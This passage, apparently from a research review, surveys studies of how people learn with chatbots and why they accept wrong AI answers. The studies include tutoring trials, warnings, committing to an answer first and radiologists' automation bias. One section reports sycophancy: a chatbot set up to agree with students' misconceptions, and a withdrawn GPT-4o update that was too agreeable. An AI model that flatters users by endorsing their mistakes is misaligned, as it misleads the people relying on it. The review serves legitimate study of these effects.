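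The trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. It covered four maths topics, with a 90-minute practice session for each. Teachers first reviewed material they had already taught. Students then worked on practice problems, and finally all of them took an exam without notes, books or AI.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only course notes and the textbook. Another also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a plain chat window much like ChatGPT's. The last group had a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had given the correct solutions and told to offer hints instead of answers.

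| Practice with | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

These are relative changes. If the students without AI had averaged 60 points on the exam, those who had practised with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 50.

Bastani and colleagues found that students often used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", asking for solutions and copying them. Students with the hint version more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. According to The Hechinger Report, students with the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the hint version wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Students who don't know that their skills have slipped have no reason to check a chatbot's answers more carefully.

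The plain chatbot answered only about half of the problems correctly. It used a wrong method on 42% and got the arithmetic wrong on 8%. These errors probably help explain why practice grades rose so much less with the plain chatbot than with the hint version, which had the correct solutions. But the two versions also gave different kinds of help, so the difference in grades doesn't show how many wrong answers students accepted.

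The errors also make the exam result harder to interpret, because students may have learned less either from copying answers instead of working them out or from reading so many wrong solutions. The hint version removed both problems, so comparing the two versions can't separate their effects. A chatbot of late 2026 would get very few high-school maths problems wrong, so a repeat of the trial would now find little harm if the errors were the main cause. If copying was the main cause, the harm could be as large as before or larger, since copying would earn better practice grades.

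Later experiments suggest that copying is at least part of the cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports large experiments with a recent model on arithmetic and reading comprehension, where the model's wrong answers are less likely to explain the results. People who used AI and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This matters for checking too, because checking an answer by solving the problem again takes persistence.

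Students who learn with a chatbot don't always do worse later. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who learned with an AI assistant did not do significantly worse on six later problems than people who learned without one. Assistant users who also received feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking asked for fewer solutions and did better on those problems. A reward for effort made no significant difference.

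Studies of ordinary coursework are harder to interpret. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students learning to write proofs got higher homework scores with AI but showed no clear improvement on new proofs. Those who sent a chatbot more messages did worse on the next exam. But students less confident in their ability used AI more, and might have done worse anyway.

### Three trials from 2026

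Three large trials from 2026 produced a clear gain, a small gain and a loss. Their results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are.

The clear gain comes from a trial in Sierra Leone, described in Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a teaching feature of Google's Gemini chatbot. For eight weeks in late 2025, teachers used it in half of their maths lessons. In these lessons, they introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up the main points.

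On a maths test that an outside organisation wrote and ran, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 SD higher than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The Gemini lessons also added tablets or computers, work in pairs and a fixed lesson plan, and the trial doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so training alone can't explain the gain.

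Students who were already good at maths benefited most. The gain was about 0.2 SD larger for each SD that a student scored above average at the start, so a student one SD above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD or so, compared with about 0.06 SD for a student one SD below. The students who gained least would probably also find a wrong answer hardest to spot.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. The students had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and maths software.

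The students with Khan Academy and Khanmigo gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Judging by other research, the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI would have produced about the same gain.

The AI tutor may have added so little because students barely used it. Nearly all tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Many of the others were clicks on suggested prompts or short answers to the tutor's questions. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to the tutor.

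The study that found a loss took place at the University of Maryland. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost wanted a study before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. For *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and drew on course materials that the instructors selected.

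Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all 2,379 students, grades were 0.29 SD lower with access, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions.

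The assistant probably didn't cause such a large drop. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole 0.29 SD drop came from the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by an average of 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD. That would take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe for a tool that many of them used only once.

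The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for instance if instructors relied on it and offered less help themselves. But the two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance, since there were only 15 in each. Course grades are also a weaker measure of unaided performance than an exam without AI, because they depend on how an instructor marks and can include homework done with any chatbot.

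### Why do the results differ?

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' role | planned and led each lesson | supervised practice sessions | made the tool available |
| Did the AI give answers? | rarely (2% of its messages) | designed not to | yes, by default |
| Use of the AI | 69% of students reached 12 hours | median student wrote to it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | about 15% of students ever used it |
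| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The differences in teachers' involvement fit the results well. In Sierra Leone, using Gemini was part of the lesson, whereas the Maryland students could ignore the assistant, and most did. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD at other universities when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, which suggests that the Maryland result doesn't apply to higher education in general. The trial mostly used supervised pen-and-paper exams, which are much better evidence of unaided performance than course grades.

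Withholding answers seems to prevent harm more reliably than it produces gains. In the Turkish trial, students who got hints did no better or worse on the exam than students without AI. Tennessee students using Khanmigo, which also withheld answers, learned about as much as they probably would have from Khan Academy alone. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer, but so few students used it that the trial can't show whether giving direct answers did any damage.

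Students also have to use a tutor to learn from it. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that students preparing for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school, gained about as much with AI tutors as with human tutors. Any difference was probably smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation of the gains. These students received lessons and practice problems from their tutor, whereas the Tennessee students could finish a session without writing to Khanmigo.

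However, the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot heavily to get answers learned less. Barshay also describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona, whose teachers could assign them problems on a site with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a later maths test than similar students who solved fewer, but they may simply have been more motivated.

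These comparisons can't show how much each factor contributes, because the trials also differed in country, age group and what the comparison group did. Gemini lessons replaced ordinary teaching in a country with few qualified maths teachers, while many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo had other practice software.

### Learning by correcting one's own errors

Students often don't ask for help after a mistake, but an AI tutor can offer it automatically. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested this with 400 American adults recruited online. All had failed a screening question asking for an equation describing a simple fence.

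The participants then practised on three harder fence problems. In one, a rectangular yard has sides x and y, with a 10-foot gap for a gate in one of the x sides. The owner has 500 feet of fencing, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, removing the whole side instead of just the gate. The tutor, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked for the perimeter without a gate and then asked whether the gate took up the entire side. After two more attempts, the participant found the right equation.

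About a quarter of the participants got this tutor. The others saw the correct equation, either on its own, with a general explanation, or with an added explanation of their particular mistake. The tutor led people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On three new problems of the kinds they had practised, tutored participants scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than those who got explanations. Explanations did not reliably help more than seeing the correct equation alone.

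The benefit only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). It did not extend to two other problems, one of which combined several of the skills. The tutored group also practiced for about 13 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. The test followed immediately, so how much people remembered later is unknown.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get their next attempt right. Gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant. They appeared when students had AI help while practising with the goal of three correct answers in a row, and mainly on material they had practised.

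Correcting an equation is closer to checking a chatbot's answer than solving a new problem is, because the learner has to work out what is wrong with something already written. A participant could have tested x + 2y = 500 by trying a yard with x = 100 and y = 155. Its perimeter is 510 feet, so it needs 500 feet of fence after leaving out the 10-foot gate, but x + 2y comes to 410. However, the tutor told participants when their equation was wrong, so they practised locating and fixing an error without having to notice that there was one.

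### Do lower unaided scores mean that students catch fewer errors?

Bastani's trial measured how well students solved problems once they no longer had the chatbot. Neither it nor the three trials from 2026 tested whether students who had practised with the plain chatbot later accepted more wrong answers from an AI. So the claim that students who lose skill will miss more errors is an inference, though a reasonable one.

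Suppose a student can solve 60% of a set of problems and checks every chatbot answer by solving the problem herself. She can catch at most about 60% of the errors. If practice with a plain chatbot lowered her unaided performance by 17%, as in the Turkish trial, that limit would fall to about 50%, a drop of 10 percentage points. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected 22 percentage points more wrong answers when they received payment and feedback. This rough comparison suggests that after a few practice sessions, a student's willingness to check may matter more than the skill she has lost. Years of practice with a chatbot could cause a larger loss, but a trial of four sessions can't show whether they do.

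Some studies have measured parts of both what people learn and how well they catch errors. Li's study of planted errors in a statistics chatbot recorded error reports and practice scores, but learners could use the chatbot while practising. Steinbach and colleagues measured learning and asked people to rate the accuracy of the AI feedback they were learning with. Those ratings don't show whether the practice changed people's ability to catch errors later.

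*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) describes a four-week study of how well people can tell true information from false. Participants made better judgements when they could talk to an AI, but their accuracy on new items without it fell steadily over the four weeks. Trattner (2026) points out in *Verification Learning Theory* that the study had no comparison group, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. The participants were also judging false information in general, not the AI's own mistakes.

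Trattner proposes that skill and checking may affect each other in both directions. In his theory, people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and they check less when an assistant seems reliable. He models how reliable it seems as

(κρ + m)/(κ + n)

where ρ is the reliability people were told to expect, n is the number of its verdicts they have seen, m is the number of those that were right, and κ is how many verdicts' worth of weight they give to what they were told. Suppose someone hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this the weight of 10 verdicts. After 30 correct verdicts in a row, the assistant seems (8 + 30)/40 = 95% reliable, so the person checks less and gets less practice at judging.

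If this theory is right, a more accurate assistant could leave people less able to judge without it, even if they read a correct explanation after every answer. Trattner has so far tested the theory only in simulations. He notes that its assumption about explanations is least plausible for beginners, who can learn a lot from studying worked examples.

Researchers could measure both effects directly by randomly assigning students to practise with or without a chatbot and then giving everyone two tests. One would be an ordinary exam without AI. In the other, students would judge chatbot solutions on the same topics, some right and some wrong, so that the researchers could calculate each group's false acceptance and false rejection rates.

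## Why do students leave answers unchecked, and what makes them check?

Students may not look for a chatbot's mistakes even when they could find them. In Skitka's flight simulations, students followed recommendations that contradicted the gauges in front of them, and many people in Shaw and Nave's experiments adopted wrong answers they could have tested in seconds. Researchers have proposed several reasons, most of which suggest a remedy. But a remedy can lower the false acceptance rate just by making students warier, so researchers also need to report how often students accepted correct answers, which they didn't do in several of the trials.

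### Checking takes effort and usually finds nothing

In an invented example, a chatbot gets 5% of a student's problems wrong, and she can catch four in five of its errors by checking each answer for three minutes. Over 100 problems, she would spend five hours checking and catch four errors, or one every 75 minutes on average. Most of her checks would only confirm the chatbot's answer. If she stopped checking and never saw the correct answers, she wouldn't notice the errors she missed. A student in this position could give up checking without being lazy or gullible.

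One piece of evidence for this explanation is that Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when the researchers paid them for being right and told them how they had done.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes what people do on screen when they let a chatbot's errors through. In the study, 77 people from two universities used a GPT-4 chatbot with planted errors to rank 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task, and a browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

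Some of the errors were easy to check. For example, according to the article, sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot's summary changed this to cells. A participant could have caught that by looking at the article, which was open on the same screen.

On the trip-planning task, people who let many errors through typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. People who let few through pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. On the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. The others read its reply and then ranked the items themselves. Only people who let few errors through on the trip-planning task tended to read the instructions closely at the start.

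These are correlations, and some follow partly from how overreliance was measured. For the summary and the trip plan, Liu and colleagues counted the planted errors in the finished text, and anyone who pastes a whole reply also pastes its errors. Copying therefore describes overreliance more than it explains it. Reading the task first doesn't directly affect the error count, which makes that correlation more interesting. But a motivated student might both read the task and check the answers, so telling everyone to read more carefully might not help.

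The effort of checking doesn't explain well how nine people behaved on the ranking task. They noticed a problem and tried to resolve it, but only by asking the chatbot that had made the error. They paused for a long time and then typed and deleted text in the chat window, apparently because they doubted its ranking. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot had ranked matches as crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited, when in fact a match won't burn there at all. But the researchers had told the chatbot to justify its ranking if anyone asked, and these participants ended up accepting it. One wrote that after a discussion "it convinced me".

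### Do warnings make people look?

If students skip checks because they expect to find nothing, a warning about errors should give them a reason to check. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with an invented medical task. Participants had to decide whether images of tissue contained more dark or light cells, which people can do well without help. A simulated AI gave a recommendation on each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

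The 175 participants in the first experiment were university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no information about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 adults recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included a group that got no advice from the AI.

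The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI's wrong advice | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
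| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message seems to have helped students tell right advice from wrong. Students who read it misclassified 7% of the comparable images on which the AI was right, compared with 5% for students given no information. If the message had only made them warier by that amount, their errors on the wrong advice would have fallen from 29% to about 24%, but they fell to 13%. The general warning in the second experiment also reduced errors on the wrong advice, without affecting errors on comparable images where the advice was right. This is probably because anyone who looked carefully at these images could classify them, and the warnings made more students look carefully.

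In the third experiment, though, people who got the general warning followed nearly as much wrong advice as people who didn't, and both groups did far worse than people without AI. Averaged over the second and third experiments, the general warning lowered errors from about 32% to 24%, so it probably helps a little but doesn't prevent most of the harm.

Vicente and Matute also conclude that the warning in the third experiment stopped people from repeating the AI's mistakes once the AI was gone. Their evidence is that the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had AI advice, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warning helped. The evidence is similarly weak for the researchers' advice to state an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. People who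 saw the "20% wrong" message did better than those who saw the "80% correct" one, but the difference was not significant.

People who got no warning generally knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, students given no information about its accuracy guessed afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and the two groups given information guessed less accurately. Yet the students given no information followed more of the wrong advice than either of the other groups. So a warning may help more by reminding students to check than by telling them something new about the AI.

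A warning can't give students knowledge they don't have, and physics problems are much harder to check than coloured cells. Jones and colleagues warned their participants, but the chatbot still persuaded many of them to give up correct answers.

### Checking only when an answer looks wrong

The learners who used Li's faulty statistics chatbot often checked a reply only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. A student who has no answer of her own may notice no conflict when the chatbot is wrong, and so may not check. An obvious remedy is to make her commit to an answer before she sees the chatbot's.

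Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order with a simulated AI. They asked 150 adults in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Half the participants judged each case alone, then saw the assessment and could confirm or change it. The others saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement on a new screen.

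Of the people who hadn't yet seen the wrong assessment, 66% judged the third case correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. Most of this advantage disappeared when the first group saw the assessment too. At that step, 43% of them gave the right verdict, compared with 34% of the other group, which was not a significant difference. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the researchers removed the ambiguous statements. About 30% of each group gave the right verdict on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

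Most people who changed their minds didn't adopt the AI's verdict. In the first experiment, participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt. Of the 74 who judged the third case before seeing the AI's assessment, 32 ended with the right verdict, 10 with the AI's wrong one, and 32 with "medium". A false acceptance rate of 14% would make this group look fairly resistant to the AI's mistake, but fewer than half got the case right.

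Committing first therefore didn't make people much better at using the AI's advice. It did produce judgements that the AI hadn't influenced, and those were more accurate when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment they were less accurate when it was right, but this difference disappeared in the second. Agudo and colleagues describe a more favourable result from an earlier experiment on choosing ingredients for meals. People who decided before seeing wrong AI advice followed it less often and performed better, though it still influenced them somewhat.

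Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide before the AI gives a second opinion, and that someone else should settle any disagreement. A student working alone has nobody to settle it, but she could solve the problem again when she and the AI disagree. Their experiments didn't test whether people would do this if told to.

Learning which kinds of question a chatbot tends to get wrong could also give students a reason to check answers that look fine. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard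 deviations).

Some of this improvement could come from practice, because the second test used the same questions and the study had no comparison group. Participants' accuracy in predicting the model's performance rose from 13% before the lesson to 87% afterwards on general-facts questions. But it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that didn't fit them.

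Predicting that a model will struggle with a topic is also different from spotting a wrong answer. Stringham and colleagues considered a topic worth teaching if the model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. If a topic only just met this threshold, a student who rejected every answer on it would lose two right answers for each error she avoided. The lesson would help her tell right answers from wrong ones if she used it to decide which to check, but the study didn't ask participants to check any.

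An earlier study with the same questions and lessons found no improvement in people's accuracy when they worked with the model. Stringham and colleagues point out that people may know they shouldn't trust a model on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves.

Teaching students where a chatbot tends to fail may help less as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked at school maths problems sorted by the skill they required, leaving out one skill on which accuracy was 0%. Five skills met their threshold for weakness in GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 38% of its errors. In GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one skill met the threshold, and it accounted for 11% of errors. A short list of weak topics would therefore have warned students about few of GPT-4o's errors, and teachers would have to rewrite the list whenever the model changed.

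### When a good explanation hides a wrong answer

The Göttingen physics study and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggested that a clear, confident explanation can make a wrong answer look competent. One way to address this is to change how the chatbot writes.

Li and colleagues tried two changes in their 2026 study, which again used chatbots that made errors. One was to shorten the chatbot's replies. With shorter replies, learners were better at detecting errors in logic, probably because a bad step is easier to see with less text around it. But they didn't consult other resources any more often, and they would usually need another source to catch a false statement of fact.

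The other change was to have the chatbot express uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. Uncertainty expressed in every reply doesn't help a student tell which replies are wrong. She can check them all, or discount them all and lose the right ones too. Li and colleagues mention that learners stopped using the chatbot, so the drop in wrong answers adopted probably came at least partly from learners rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. They recommend making the signal more credible, which would require the chatbot to express more doubt when it is wrong than when it is right.

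Teachers can also leave the chatbot as it is and train students to look past the writing. Borse and colleagues had the nine lab groups critique one AI solution before judging a harder one. The training took about half an hour, with questions on the solution's description of the problem, choice of physics, application of that physics, mathematics and logic.

The trained groups found more real weaknesses than the groups that had solved a problem instead, but the training may have prepared them for one weakness in particular. When asked during training what they would verify before accepting the solution, some groups named its graph, which showed only a rough shape. The harder solution's main fault was also a rough graph where the problem needed a calculated one. Some of the trained groups' other criticisms were about notation that differed from the course's, which makes a solution harder to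 follow but not wrong. The researchers also assigned whole lab sections to each kind of preparation, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Even so, the trained groups seem to have done more than become suspicious, because they could usually point to a real problem. But every group judged the same incomplete solution. To test whether trained students can tell correct solutions from flawed ones, a study would also have to give them a correct one and see whether they find fault with it.

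A quicker approach is to ask students to reflect before they give a final answer. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, reports an experiment with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university. Two of the three groups answered 24 reasoning questions with help from ChatGPT (GPT-5.4). One of these groups also had to give their own reason for each answer, say which parts of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and say what would make them reject its advice. This group reportedly accepted wrong advice 39.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the other ChatGPT group.

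That would be one of the largest effects of any remedy, but the published figures contradict each other. Ren reports that, in the group without the reflection questions, ChatGPT's advice was right 66.3% of the time and students' final answers matched it 59% of the time. From these figures and the 62.4%, we can work out what must have happened on every 100 questions.

| | Student's answer matches the advice | Student's answer differs | Total |
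|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 38.0 | 28.3 | 66.3 |
| Advice is wrong | 21.0 | 12.7 | 33.7 |
| Total | 59.0 | 41.0 | 100 |

Each question had one correct answer. Students were therefore right on the 38.0 questions where they matched right advice, and wrong on the 28.3 where they differed from it. They were also wrong on the 21.0 where they matched wrong advice. On the remaining 12.7, they may have picked the correct answer or another wrong one. Their final accuracy could be at most

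38.0 + 12.7 = 50.7%

Ren reports 72.4%. For the group with the reflection questions, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 54%, but Ren reports 75.1%. Rounding can't explain gaps of more than 20 percentage points, so at least one of the figures for each group must be wrong, and it could be the acceptance rate. The experiment therefore provides no usable evidence about whether reflection questions work.

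### When the chatbot agrees with a mistake

If a student tells a chatbot what she thinks the answer is, it may agree with her even when she is wrong and give reasons for the wrong answer. Researchers call this tendency to agree too readily with users sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured how this can affect problem solving. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong with each program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with a chatbot. For one program the chatbot went along with their misconceptions, and for the other it corrected them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

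One of the programs was supposed to find people with high incomes in data with about ten low-income people for every high-income one. A program that labelled everyone as low-income would be right about 91% of the time but would find no high-income people. A student who looked only at overall accuracy could easily think it worked well. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of high-income people the program finds with the share of people it labels as high-income who actually are.

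Students who used the corrective chatbot closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the score of a fully repaired one. Students who used the agreeable chatbot closed 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement.

Students expressed misconceptions and followed advice at similar rates with both chatbots, but they spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice when the chatbot was agreeable, and 3% when it was corrective. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem that didn't exist, got irrelevant code to fix it, and spent several exchanges trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

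Twelve of the 24 students noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and another five noticed only differences such as formatting or tone. On average, students rated the two as about equally helpful and reliable. Some who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed their own questions. One student said a chatbot should correct them if they were wrong. A student who expects this will take the chatbot's agreement, or even its silence, as confirmation and see no reason to check.

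The corrective chatbot improved the students' work, but this doesn't show that it made them better at spotting bad advice, because it pointed out their mistakes for them. It could do so because a separate model had the list of planted mistakes and passed on what each student had misunderstood. An ordinary chatbot doesn't have this help, and the researchers had told the other chatbot to agree, so the gap between 5% and 49% is probably larger than the gain from making an ordinary chatbot less agreeable.

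Correction doesn't always work either. One student was sure that a program with only six inputs couldn't be overfitting, which means matching its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The corrective chatbot correctly said that the program was overfitting and suggested repairs. The student ignored the repairs and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for suggesting them. Here, the conflict with the student's own belief made the student suspicious of a correct answer.

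Students can avoid some of this by not telling the chatbot what they think. While trying out their experiment, Bo and colleagues found that the two chatbots behaved much alike if people asked an open question such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", so they steered participants away from such questions. A student could write down her own answer first, keep it out of the chat, and then compare it with a reply that it hasn't influenced. None of these experiments tested that combination, though, and the people who judged the criminal cases first often abandoned a correct verdict once they saw a different one.

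## Do the findings carry over to people whose job is to check AI output?

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and nobody had hired them to catch a machine's mistakes. To draw conclusions about overseers from their results, we need an argument like this:

1. Students often accept wrong AI answers, even in subjects they have studied.
2. People who oversee AI systems face much the same task as these students.
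3. So overseers will often miss the AI's errors.

How often students accept wrong answers depends on the conditions. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students accepted only 8% of the wrong solutions when judging short answers about basic concepts. The German physics students accepted 37% or 57% of ChatGPT's wrong replies to Olympiad problems, depending on how one counts neutral ratings. The argument is therefore stronger for overseers whose work resembles the Olympiad problems, where errors are hard to find.

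Overseers may face a rather different task from students. Students are novices, a wrong answer loses them a few marks, and in many of the studies nobody told them to check. A radiologist has years of training, has to answer for a missed tumour and knows that checking is part of the job. These differences should help overseers catch more errors than students do.

Other features of the job make checking harder. Overseers often have more cases waiting, and they may not find out for years, if ever, that they let an error through. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback didn't learn to distrust a bad advisor.

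An overseer may also know less than the model. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with their usual reference sources had a median score of 74%, and those who could also use GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If these doctors had reviewed GPT-4's answers, they would often have been wrong when they disagreed. Doctors with access to GPT-4 may have rejected a lot of good advice, though the trial didn't measure why it helped them so little.

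### Does experience protect people from wrong advice?

In the best-known experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

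| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience did much better than less experienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

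These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 40. The false acceptance rate is also uncertain, because a radiologist could choose a category that was neither the correct one nor the suggested one. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

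*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar gap. The clinicians in the study, some experienced and some inexperienced, made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

A 2026 study that Sánchez reviews did measure how people performed without AI. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it, a drop of almost half. The students in Skitka's flight simulations made the same kind of mistake when their automated aid gave no prompt. The screening study was small, though, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

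Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared students with professionals. In 2021 they recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who take X-rays and in some cases interpret them. Each participant received three X-ray examinations of a hand or arm, from a set of 21, and judged whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, followed by the AI's diagnosis, and could change their answers. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

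| | AI right: accuracy before advice | AI right: accuracy after advice | AI wrong: accuracy before advice | AI wrong: accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students also said more often that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers). Both results fit the idea that expertise gives some protection.

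But the evidence is thin. The qualified radiographers made only 39 final decisions after wrong advice, so a fall of 4.3 points amounts to fewer than two decisions. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the students' in any condition. Neither group did well even before the advice. Students were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and qualified radiographers about 57%. More than four in ten participants used a phone, which is a poor way to look at X-rays. Participants also judged single images before the AI's advice and whole examinations after it, so their accuracy before and after isn't fully comparable.

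Before they saw any advice, participants did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%). Human oversight should be most useful when the AI fails on cases that people find easier, which makes it more worrying that the wrong advice still made participants less accurate on average.

### Do training and high stakes help?

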